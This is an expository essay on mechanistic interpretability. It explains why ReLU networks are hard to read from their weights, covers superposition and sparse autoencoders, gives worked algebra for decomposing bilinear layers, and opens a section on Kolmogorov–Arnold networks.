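# Bilinear layers and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks: can a neural network be read from its weights?

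## What it means to read a network from its weights

A neural network is a mathematical function that contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm sets them by running the network on one example after another and shifting each weight a little to reduce the error. Because no engineer picks the weights, no one knows when training ends what steps the network takes to get from its input to its output. Anyone who has the file can look at every weight, but they will see only millions or billions of unlabeled numbers.

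Mechanistic interpretability tries to translate trained networks into steps a person can follow. As Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, most current work starts from activations, the intermediate numbers a network produces while processing a particular input. Researchers hope that two network designs will let a person learn what a network computes more directly, from its weights or from plots of the functions the weights define. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear maps of its input together, and a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) has a learnable function of one variable on each connection.

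### An ordinary layer with two inputs

The usual building block is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. It applies a linear map (multiply the inputs by weights and add up), passes each resulting number through a fixed nonlinear function, and usually applies a second linear map to the results. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, MLP layers alternate with attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. According to *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023), about two thirds of the weights are in the MLPs.

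Take an MLP with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose someone wants to know, from the weights alone, what x₁ does to y. There are two paths from x₁ to the output. Along the path through h₁ the weights multiply to 1, along the path through h₂ they multiply to −1, and the two cancel. So x₁ should make no difference. The same sum for x₂ comes to 2, which suggests that the network computes y = 2x₂. Without the ReLUs that would be the whole truth. With them it holds only for some inputs:

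| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | y | Formula that holds near this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 | y = 2x₂ |
| (1, 3) | 4 | 0 | 4 | y = x₁ + x₂ |
| (1, −3) | 0 | 4 | −4 | y = x₂ − x₁ |
| (−3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | y = 0 |

A small increase in x₁ leaves the output unchanged at (3, 1), raises it at (1, 3) and lowers it at (1, −3). The weights are the same at all three points, but different neurons are on, and which ones are on depends on both inputs together.

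Geometrically, each neuron's sum is exactly zero along a line in the space of inputs, and these lines cut the space into pieces. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a ReLU network as a collection of linear models, one for each piece. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains that each further layer of a deep network cuts the pieces up again. The toy network has four pieces. Even a tiny layer of 512 neurons has 2⁵¹² conceivable on/off patterns, and although the geometry rules out many of them, too many remain for anyone to read one by one.

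Sharkey gives an algebraic version of the same complaint. He writes the layer as m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where Wx is the linear map, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and m(x) is a "modifier vector" of ones and zeros that shows which neurons are on. In the toy network, m is (1, 1) at the input (3, 1) and (1, 0) at the input (1, 3). In general, each entry of m is the output of a neuron's nonlinear function divided by its input, so computing m requires running the network first. Sharkey calls this circular. That seems a little strong for ReLU, since each switch is an inequality we can write down. For example, h₂ is on when x₁ exceeds x₂. The real problem is that each switch responds to the whole input at once, so a layer with a thousand inputs has no fixed list of contributions, from single inputs or from pairs of them, that a reader could look up and add together.

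### Features, and neurons that stand for several

Even if the addition worked, a reader would still need to know what each weight's input and output represent. In the first layer of an image classifier, the inputs are pixels. In deeper layers, they are the outputs of earlier layers, which have no labels. Olah's informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables. A reader learns nothing from a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y represent.

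The variables in a network might turn out to be what researchers call "features", a term that is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several definitions. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes any property that a protein-folding model may represent but chemists don't yet understand. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. For most purposes, a feature can be defined more loosely as a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations.

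The activations of a layer with 512 neurons are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a feature's direction is a direction in that space. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the point lies along its direction. If two features with directions d₁ and d₂ are present at strengths a₁ and a₂, the activations are a₁d₁ + a₂d₂. The best-known support for this comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to encode words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

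A single neuron is also a direction, along one of the axes. The nonlinear function acts on each axis separately, so features may tend to line up with the axes. When a feature lines up with an axis, that neuron responds to one concept and is called monosemantic. Some neurons in image models are monosemantic, including a handful of curve detectors that researchers have studied in great detail. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and they appear to be common. According to a LessWrong post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, and only 5,203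 of the explanations captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. The number may be low partly because GPT-4 explained some neurons poorly.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues produced it deliberately by training small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present nearly all the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each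 of its neighbours. The network can tolerate this interference because features that are usually absent seldom occur together, and because a ReLU can clip small errors to zero. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so spaces with many dimensions have room for far more features. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

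### The search for units with one meaning

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tried to make features line up with neurons by changing the network's architecture. The method is no longer used, but what happened to it bears on every later attempt at a readable design. It replaces the usual nonlinear function with x × softmax(x), where softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with nearly all of the total going to the largest numbers. A signal concentrated on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while a signal spread over four, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

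Members of the team then judged neurons from the new models and from ordinary ones without knowing which was which. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at the text that activated it most strongly, and asked whether a single rule covered at least 80% of those activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% in the ordinary models to about 60% in the new ones. In the largest, with 64 layers and about 50 billion weights, the increase was smaller, from 33% to 42%.

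On its own, the new function made a model perform like one 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the performance by adding a LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a whole vector to a standard size. But when the softmax has shrunk a feature spread thinly over many neurons, the rescaling restores it to full size for later layers. One researcher sorted about a thousand activations of a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", and found that weak activations fell on unrelated text much more often after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and he knew what he was looking for. Still, the result fits the suspicion that these models had some neurons that were easy to interpret and other features where an inspector would not look. The team warned that this could give researchers a false sense of having understood everything. They later added that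 they had lost confidence in their own measure, because a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to the rest.

Bricken and colleagues kept trying to build models without superposition, and went as far as letting only one neuron in a layer be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with an example. Suppose that a text always contains exactly one of four equally likely features, each of which calls for a different next word, and that the network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only the first feature, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two of the features, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron has the lower loss, even without any superposition.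 Removing superposition, which is one cause of polysemantic neurons, therefore does not eliminate them, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would yield a fully monosemantic language model.

Their alternative was to leave the neurons as they were and look for directions. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector x as

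x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

with b a constant vector, the d's a large dictionary of directions, and the f's the strengths at which each is present. Training penalises both the error of the reconstruction and the total of the strengths, so that for any one input all but a few of the f's are zero. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors, and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 directions. One of these responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text and 81% of the text on which the direction is active. No neuron does anything similar; the closest responds to a jumble of non-English languages. A colleague who scored samples blind, over the whole range from weak to strong activation, gave the median neuron 0, meaning that he could not even guess what it stood for. The directions got a median of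 12, on a scale where anything above 8 struck the team as quite interpretable.

That is a large improvement, but the method has drawbacks. It needs a lot of data, and what it finds reflects the data as well as the model. The reconstruction is also approximate. Substituting it for the real activations preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. There is no single correct dictionary either. A dictionary of 512 directions had one for base64, a way of encoding files as text, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three and one of 16,384 had even more. Pearce and colleagues' main complaint is that an SAE identifies features without showing how the network forms them. Tracing a feature back through an MLP would still require going through the neurons, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda note in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a typical SAE feature combines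 a very large number of them, each with its own nonlinear function.

### Three senses of "readable"

People may mean different things when they call a network readable. They may mean that its computation can be written exactly. Taken literally, this is true of every network, because the weights and the rule for applying them are an exact description. A more useful requirement is a formula that holds for every input without being split into cases, and whose terms add up to the output. The ReLU example has no such formula, but without the ReLUs it has one, y = 2x₂.

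They may instead mean that a person can inspect each part separately, and that what the person learns about it still holds when the parts work together. The tidy neurons in the softmax experiment did not meet this standard, because the LayerNorm changed their outputs.

Or they may mean that a person can say what a part stands for, and that this description predicts how the part behaves on inputs the person has not seen.

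These properties are easy to confuse, but one can be present without another. A compiled program is exact, and an engineer can inspect it instruction by instruction, but it may mean nothing to them until someone works out what its variables hold. The Arabic-script direction is nearly the opposite, with a clear meaning but a place in a decomposition that leaves about a fifth of the layer's contribution unaccounted for. An architecture can guarantee exactness, and perhaps separate inspection too, but whether the parts mean anything depends on what the network learned.

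There is one good reason to hope that an exact description of a network might also be meaningful. Olah allows that, in special cases, a researcher can rewrite a network to eliminate its intermediate activations, leaving a direct relation between inputs and outputs. People already understand both, since the inputs are words or pixels and the outputs are words or labels. Transformers without MLP layers come close enough to these cases for the rewriting to work. Ordinary MLPs prevent it, but Sharkey argues that bilinear layers would allow it. He also hopes that, if a large model has an astronomically large number of features, one might understand how the weights construct them without ever having to list them. He left it to experiment whether this can be done.

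Olah, however, takes the more general view that breaking activations into independently understandable pieces is arguably the central task of the field. Most layers in a deep network have neither words nor pixels as inputs or outputs. The question for both bilinear layers and KANs is therefore whether reading the weights removes the need to find neurons or other units that each represent one concept, or whether it gives an exact equation in variables that no one has yet identified.

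## The case for bilinear layers: every output is a sum of pairwise interactions

In a 2023 note, Sharkey proposes removing the nonlinear function from a type of layer that language models already use. He shows that the resulting bilinear layer is simple enough to decompose with standard algebra. Pearce and colleagues, including Sharkey, developed this into a set of practical methods, which they presented at ICLR in 2025. They claim that bilinear layers can replace ordinary MLPs with little loss in performance, and that researchers can then work out what a layer computes by decomposing its weights, without running it on any data.

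### From a gated layer to a bilinear one

Many current language models use a variant of the MLP called a gated layer, or GLU. It applies two linear maps to the same input x, passes one of the results through a nonlinear function σ, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and applies a final linear map P:

GLU(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx))

The idea behind the name is that σ(Vx) acts as a gate, which determines how much of each entry of Wx gets through. In SwiGLU, a common version, σ is the swish function, swish(z) = z × sigmoid(z), where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A bilinear layer is what remains without σ:

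P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

A bilinear layer is not linear, because it multiplies the outputs of two linear maps. Doubling x doubles both factors, so it quadruples the output. A stack of these layers can therefore compute functions that a stack of linear layers cannot. The layer also performs well, which is part of its appeal to Sharkey. In language models with about 120 million weights, it does at least as well as an MLP with ReLU and only slightly worse than SwiGLU.

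A simple example has two inputs and one neuron, with W = (1, 0), V = (0, 1) and P = 1. Then Wx is x₁, Vx is x₂, and the output is the product x₁x₂. For the input (3, 2), the output is 6.

### A fixed weight for every pair of inputs

In a layer with more inputs, each neuron multiplies one weighted sum by another. Let Wₐᵢ be the weight in W that connects input i to neuron a, and Vₐⱼ the weight in V that connects input j to the same neuron. Multiplying out the brackets gives

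(Σᵢ Wₐᵢxᵢ)(Σⱼ Vₐⱼxⱼ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ WₐᵢVₐⱼ xᵢxⱼ

Each term on the right multiplies two inputs by a weight that stays the same whatever the input values are. The toy ReLU network had no such fixed list of contributions.

The weights WₐᵢVₐⱼ fit in a square table with a row and a column for each input. Pearce and colleagues call this table the neuron's interaction matrix. Stacking the tables of all the neurons gives a three-dimensional block of numbers, or third-order tensor, with entries

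bₐᵢⱼ = WₐᵢVₐⱼ

A reader can also pick a pair of inputs and look up in the block how much that pair contributes to each neuron.

For the neuron that computes x₁x₂, the table has a 1 in row 1, column 2, and zeros everywhere else. So it has a weight of 1 on x₁x₂ and a weight of 0 on x₂x₁. These are the same number, of course, and only the sum of the two weights matters. We can therefore split the 1 evenly:

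| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | ½ |
| x₂ | ½ | 0 |

The same step works for any interaction matrix. Every square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, where the entries for (i, j) and (j, i) are equal, and an antisymmetric part, where they are opposite. In the output, each antisymmetric entry meets its opposite and cancels, so that part never contributes anything. Pearce and colleagues drop it and use

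bₐᵢⱼ = ½(WₐᵢVₐⱼ + WₐⱼVₐᵢ)

The discarded part only records which weights were in W and which were in V. Swapping the two matrices doesn't change the function the layer computes, so discarding this part loses no information about the layer's behaviour.

The tensor describes a layer exactly, but it can be very large. One of the language models that Pearce and colleagues trained has layers with 512 inputs, 2,048 neurons and 512 outputs. In each layer, W, V and P together contain about 3.1 million weights. The 512 inputs form 131,328 different pairs (counting each input paired with itself). Once P is included, the tensor has one distinct entry per pair for each output, or about 67 million in total. Both the weights and the entries are too numerous to read individually, so the case for bilinear layers depends mainly on how far the tensor can be simplified.

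### Reducing one output to a sum of squares

Pearce and colleagues start by choosing a direction u in the space of the layer's outputs. It could stand for a single output, such as an image classifier's score for the digit 3, or for a feature that the layer writes into a language model's activations. To get the interaction matrix Q for that direction, they add up the neurons' tables, each multiplied by the amount its neuron contributes to u. The output along u is then

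xᵀQx = Σᵢ Σⱼ Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

A sum of symmetric matrices is symmetric, so the method works for any direction. *Bilinear Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) mentions the difference between two features as an example. Suppose the toy layer had another neuron that computed x₁². To study the first output minus this one, we subtract the new neuron's table from the first, which gives −1 for x₁ paired with itself and leaves ½ in the two off-diagonal cells. At (3, 2), the resulting table gives −9 + 6 = −3, which matches the difference between the two outputs, 6 − 9.

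Q may still have hundreds of thousands of entries. But a symmetric matrix has a useful property, which mathematicians call the spectral theorem. There is always a full set of directions v₁, v₂, …, at right angles to one another, that Q only stretches, shrinks or flips: Qvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ. The directions are the eigenvectors of Q, here with length 1, and the numbers λᵢ are its eigenvalues. In terms of these,

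Q = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ

and the output becomes

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

Each eigenvector contributes its eigenvalue times the square of x's component along it, and the output is the sum of these contributions. The sum no longer has any terms that mix two directions.

For the product x₁x₂, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. At the input (3, 2):

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | vᵢ·x | (vᵢ·x)² | Contribution |
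|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | ½ | 5/√2 | 25/2 | 25/4 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | −½ | 1/√2 | 1/2 | −1/4 |

The contributions add up to 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. The decomposition is equivalent to an identity from school algebra, x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)/2)² − ((x₁ − x₂)/2)². Any single bilinear neuron, however many inputs it has, can likewise be written as one square minus another, or as just one square when its weights in W and V point along the same line.

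Because each eigenvector's dot product with the input is squared, an eigenvector v and its opposite −v contribute equally, and the overall sign of v has no meaning. The eigenvector (1, −1)/√2 contributes equally strongly at (5, 0) and (0, 5), and not at all at (5, 5). Pearce and colleagues compare this to XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

Eigenvalues also show which parts of Q matter most. Keeping the k eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the best approximation to Q that k eigenvectors can provide. The error in the output is at most the largest discarded eigenvalue, in absolute value, times the squared length of the input. If every discarded eigenvalue is below 0.01 in absolute value and no input is longer than 10, the discarded part can't change the output by more than 1, even on untested inputs. Pearce and colleagues suggest that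 guarantees of this kind might eventually be useful for safety.

How useful this is depends on the eigenvalues. In the toy example they are equal in magnitude, so neither eigenvector can be dropped. Dropping the one with the negative eigenvalue gives 6.25 at (3, 2), close to the true answer of 6, but it gives 0.25 at (3, −2), where the true answer is −6. The algebra doesn't guarantee that a trained layer will have only a few large eigenvalues, although Pearce and colleagues found that their image classifiers did.

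The example also has two exact descriptions, and the algebra gives no reason to prefer either. Suppose x₁ is high when a sentence contains the word "bank" and x₂ is high when it mentions a river. A natural way to describe x₁x₂ is "both are present". The eigenvectors give an equally correct description, "the square of their average minus the square of half their difference", but few people would find it helpful.

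### Why the method is not exact for SwiGLU

Everything so far is exact for bilinear layers but not for SwiGLU. Putting the swish function back into the example makes the output x₁ × swish(x₂), which equals x₁x₂ × sigmoid(x₂). The weight on the pair is now sigmoid(x₂), which is about 0.88 when x₂ is 2 and about 0.12 when x₂ is −2, so a fixed table of weights can't represent it.

A bigger table of pairs would not help either. Near zero, swish(z) is z/2 + z²/4 plus higher powers of z. When z is a weighted sum of inputs, multiplying z² by another weighted sum produces products of three inputs, and the higher powers produce products of five or more. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) observe in *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier paper by part of the same team, that nonlinear activation functions typically bring in interactions of all orders. They acknowledge that their method works only for bilinear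 MLPs and so requires a change of architecture.

SwiGLU also treats its two matrices differently. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) describes this as a broken symmetry, because the two factors can be swapped in a bilinear layer but not after one has passed through a nonlinear function. In the example, x₁ × swish(x₂) is about 5.28 at (3, 2), while x₂ × swish(x₁) is about 5.72. SwiGLU therefore has no equivalent of the earlier step that discarded the half of the information in the interaction matrix that didn't affect the output.

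The two designs are nevertheless closely related. The general form of the swish function is z × sigmoid(βz), which reduces to z/2 when β is 0. A SwiGLU layer with β = 0 is therefore a bilinear layer scaled by one half, and Pearce and colleagues have used this to gradually convert an existing language model to bilinear layers.

### How tangled are the contributions?

Sharkey compares layers by what determines an input feature's contribution to an output. In a linear layer, the contribution depends only on the feature itself and how strongly it is present. In a bilinear layer, which he calls "additively pairwise nonlinear", the contribution also depends on the other features, but only through a sum of terms that each involve one of them. A standard MLP is fully nonlinear, so the contribution depends on all the other features at once and can't be written as such a sum.

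In a layer that is only pairwise nonlinear, the outputs for each feature alone and each pair of features are enough to predict the output for any larger combination. For three features, the prediction is the sum of the outputs for the three pairs minus the sum of the outputs for the three features alone, because the pairs count each feature's own contribution twice. The table applies this to two small neurons, each with three inputs that are either 0 or 1. One applies ReLU to x₁ + x₂ − x₃. The other squares the same sum, as a bilinear neuron does when W and V are the same.

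| Features present | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) | (x₁ + x₂ − x₃)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction for all three | 2 − 2 = 0 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Actual output for all three | 1 | 1 |

The prediction fails for ReLU, and we couldn't have known that from the first six rows. With more features, any combination can make a ReLU neuron produce an output that the smaller combinations don't predict. A bilinear neuron's output is always a sum of pairwise interactions, so its outputs for single features and pairs determine its output for every larger combination.

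Sharkey's ranking relies on his explicit assumption that people can understand even very large linear maps if they spend enough time on them or concentrate on the largest weights. If they can't, he writes, there is no hope of mechanistically interpreting even large linear regressions. That seems fair, but the inputs to a regression usually have names, such as income or age, unlike the inputs to a layer in the middle of a network.

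### Biases

Most practical layers add constants, called biases, to their linear maps, so that the neurons compute

(Wx + b₁) ⊙ (Vx + b₂)

To fit these into the same framework, Pearce and colleagues add one more input that always equals 1. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) calls the extended vector the "lifted input". The bias b₁ becomes an additional column of W, the bias b₂ becomes an additional column of V, and the layer is once again a plain product of two linear maps. (The formula in the paper by Pearce and colleagues contains a misprint, which is also in the conference version: it has b₂ in both places, where the column added to W should be b₁.)

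If the neuron in the running example has b₁ = 1 and b₂ = −1, it computes

(x₁ + 1)(x₂ − 1) = x₁x₂ − x₁ + x₂ − 1

which is 4 at (3, 2). Following the misprint would give (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1), which is 2. The symmetric table now has a row and a column for the constant:

| | x₁ | x₂ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| x₂ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 1 | −½ | ½ | −1 |

In an ordinary layer, a bias only shifts a neuron's sum. Here the two biases produce the linear terms −x₁ and x₂ as well as the constant −1. Pearce and colleagues therefore distinguish the interaction, linear and constant parts of the layer.

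Without biases, a bilinear layer always outputs 0 when its input is 0, and it gives the same output for x and −x. It also has no good way to pass on a single quantity. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) points out that if one factor of such a neuron shrinks to zero, the whole product does too, and that the neuron can depend on one quantity alone only by squaring it. A bias solves this, because if the weights in V are all zero and b₂ is 1, the neuron outputs Wx + b₁.

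Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models and found that this did no harm. The exception was a classifier that had to decide whether an image was similar enough to a target, which requires a threshold. They add that a layer with biases can in theory approximate all the basic logical operations, but that training often doesn't use this ability and produces squares where a constant would be enough.

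### Starting from known features, or from none

What a researcher can do with the tensor depends on what they already know. Pearce and colleagues describe three situations.

In the best case, the researcher has meaningful features for both the layer's inputs and its outputs, for example from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If the input is a sum of features dᵢ with strengths aᵢ, then the output along u is

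xᵀQx = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ dᵢᵀQdⱼ

The weight of the interaction between features i and j is dᵢᵀQdⱼ. The features don't have to be at right angles. In the running example, take d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which overlap. The input (3, 2) is 1.5d₁ + 2.5d₂. The weight of d₁ with itself is 0, that of d₂ with itself is 0.48, and that of d₁ with d₂ is 0.4. The output is 2.5² × 0.48 + 2 × 1.5 × 2.5 × 0.4 = 3 + 3 = 6, as before. The formula therefore still holds when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, where the features can't all be at right angles.

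Having few features active at a time also helps. A dictionary of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million pairs, but if only 30 features are active, as in the SAEs that Pearce and colleagues trained for their small language model, at most 465 pairs can affect the output. The interaction weights are exact, but the features have the drawbacks of SAEs. They depend on a dataset, and whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct also passes through the layer and interacts with everything else.

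If only the outputs are known, the researcher can use the eigenvectors to find which input directions matter for each output. This suits the last layer of a classifier, whose outputs have labels. For layers deeper inside a network, Pearce and colleagues again take the output directions from SAEs, and they list this reliance on SAEs as a limitation of their method. If the output directions cover the whole output space, the eigenvectors and eigenvalues are enough to rebuild the entire tensor. But the method gives a separate set of eigenvectors for each output, and these sets overlap.

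Someone who knows neither can turn to a higher-order singular value decomposition, or HOSVD. The version that Pearce and colleagues use flattens the tensor into an ordinary matrix, with a row for each output and a column for each pair of inputs. A standard singular value decomposition then writes this matrix as a sum

B = Σᵢ σᵢ u⁽ⁱ⁾ ⊗ q⁽ⁱ⁾

in order of importance. Each term combines an output direction u⁽ⁱ⁾ with an interaction matrix q⁽ⁱ⁾, and the singular value σᵢ gives its size. Suppose that a layer has one output equal to x₁x₂ and another equal to 2x₁x₂. Studying them separately would produce two sets of eigenvectors. HOSVD finds a single term, with the output direction (1, 2)/√5 and the interaction matrix for x₁x₂, and so reveals that the layer does just one thing and reports it twice.

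Pearce and colleagues tried this on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The most important output direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, mainly 5. The second separated digits by the orientation of their top stroke. Less important directions often picked out parts of digits, but were harder to describe. They didn't find the results any more interpretable than those from decomposing each digit's output separately. They expect the method to be more useful when there are many outputs, but also to take more computation.

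*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative to HOSVD called the canonical polyadic decomposition. It writes a tensor as a sum of terms, each a product of single vectors, one for each dimension of the tensor. A bilinear layer's weights already have this form, with one term per neuron. Tarasov and colleagues consider such decompositions often interpretable, and under certain conditions only one exists. But computing the smallest possible number of terms is NP-hard, so no one knows an efficient method that always works, and sometimes there is no best approximation with a given number of terms. HOSVD avoids these problems by requiring its output directions to be at right angles, but there is no particular reason to expect a network's features to be at right angles.

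### Multiplying out a transformer

A language model also has attention layers, and Sharkey shows that bilinear MLPs fit into an existing method for analysing them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) multiplied out the equations of small transformers that had attention layers but no MLPs. This turned the output into a sum of paths from the input words to the prediction. Each path runs either directly or through particular attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text. The method helped them find induction heads, which let a model continue a sequence from earlier in the text. They left out MLPs, whose nonlinear functions made multiplying out impossible.

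With a bilinear MLP it becomes possible. In a transformer with one layer, the MLP's input at each position is e + h, where e is the vector for the current word and h is what the attention heads have added. Along a chosen output direction, the MLP computes

(e + h)ᵀQ(e + h) = eᵀQe + eᵀQh + hᵀQe + hᵀQh

The term eᵀQe is the part of the MLP's output that depends only on the current word. The two middle terms combine the current word with information from elsewhere in the text, and the last term combines pieces of that information with each other. In the running example, suppose the current word supplies e = (3, 0) and attention supplies h = (0, 2). Then eᵀQe and hᵀQh are zero and the middle terms are 3 each, so the whole output of 6 comes from combining the word with its context. If there are several attention heads, h is also a sum, and hᵀQh splits into one term for every pair of heads.

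Sharkey hoped that expressions like this would let researchers define types of circuit precisely, compare the circuits in different models, and predict some of a model's behaviour without running it. But the expansion takes the attention pattern as given, because how much each head attends to each position is still a nonlinear function of the text. His equations also omit the normalisation layers that most transformers include, and he works through only the one-layer case, leaving deeper transformers to the reader.

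### Understanding how features are built instead of listing them

The most ambitious part of Sharkey's argument is his hope that researchers could avoid having to list features. Superposition might make the number of features exponential in the number of neurons. He notes that no one has observed this, but if it is true, researchers could never list them all.

He responds with an analogy to computer programs, which he takes from Olah. A program that adds two numbers can run on an enormous number of inputs, but people understand it by reading its short code, not by listing the result of every run. Similarly, if a layer builds its many output features from a much smaller number of parts, by a process that people can follow, then understanding the parts and the process might be enough.

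Sharkey thinks this is close to hopeless for an ordinary MLP, because of the circularity he sees in its modifier vector (with ReLU, the pattern of neurons that are on). In a bilinear layer, the modifier is Wx, a linear function of the input, so each input feature contributes to it separately. He calls the directions that Vx can produce "default output features", and pictures Wx as strengthening, weakening or reversing them. In the running example, x₂ is the default output and x₁ modifies it. A hundred defaults and a hundred modifiers could combine in ten thousand ways, but a researcher would have only two hundred things to learn.

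The defaults and modifiers are hard to choose. A linear map has no preferred set of directions, and Sharkey admits that any choice will be somewhat arbitrary. One candidate is the singular vectors of V, which come from the weights alone. He suspects that they would be a poor choice, because the directions that matter in practice also depend on the layer's inputs. He would rather study the layer's activations on real data and look for directions that are as statistically independent as possible. His plan for avoiding a list of features therefore still requires finding a smaller list of other units.

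Sharkey labels this part of the note as more speculative than the rest and repeats the warning in his forum summary. In May 2023, in a comment on the forum post *fundamental vs applied mechanistic interpretability research*, he wrote that he was "not confident at all" in bilinear layers, which had not yet led to any successes in interpreting a real network. Dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, was one of his main bets for understanding networks comprehensively.

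Others have since taken up the general idea. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) argues that researchers should stop searching for isolated interpretable directions and try to understand how the parts of a network's representations combine. It proposes a new kind of autoencoder whose parts are quadratic functions. Researchers can analyse the geometry of these functions directly from their weights, but to find the functions they must still train a second network on a language model's activations.

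## The case for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks: one plottable function per connection

Reading a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) means looking at curves rather than the tables of numbers in a bilinear layer. Each connection applies a function learned in training, and the nodes only sum their inputs. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes the design as a promising alternative to MLPs, at least for small scientific problems.

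A reader can plot a function of one variable, unlike a function of a hundred, and may recognise the curve as a sine or a parabola. If a network consists only of such one-variable functions and additions, a reader who can name every curve has a formula for the whole network.

### The theorem behind the design

The name comes from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold established in the 1950s. For every continuous function f of n variables, each between 0 and 1, there are continuous functions of one variable, φⱼᵢ and Φⱼ, such that

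f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σⱼ Φⱼ(Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ))

where i runs from 1 to n and j from 1 to 2n + 1. The formula has two layers. Each inner function φⱼᵢ takes a single input, and adding up the inner functions in groups of n gives 2n + 1 sums. An outer function Φⱼ then acts on each sum, and a last addition gives the output. With two inputs there are ten inner functions, five sums and five outer functions. Addition is the only step that ever combines two variables.

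Some functions need far fewer pieces. The product of two positive numbers is

x₁x₂ = exp(log x₁ + log x₂)

which takes two inner functions, one sum and one outer function. For 3 and 2, the sum of the logarithms is about 1.792, and exp(1.792) is about 6.

The theorem settled a conjecture by David Hilbert that some continuous functions of three variables could not be built from continuous functions of two. Arnold refuted it, and in 1957 Kolmogorov showed that continuous functions of one variable are enough if addition is also allowed.

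For a given number of inputs, Kolmogorov's inner functions are the same for every continuous function f, and only the outer ones change. Kurková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, explains roughly how this is possible. Each inner function resembles a staircase, with flat steps and short slopes between them. With two inputs, the steps divide the square of possible inputs into small boxes separated by narrow gaps, and the sum of two inner functions sends each box to its own stretch of the number line. The outer function then assigns each stretch the value that f takes in the matching box.

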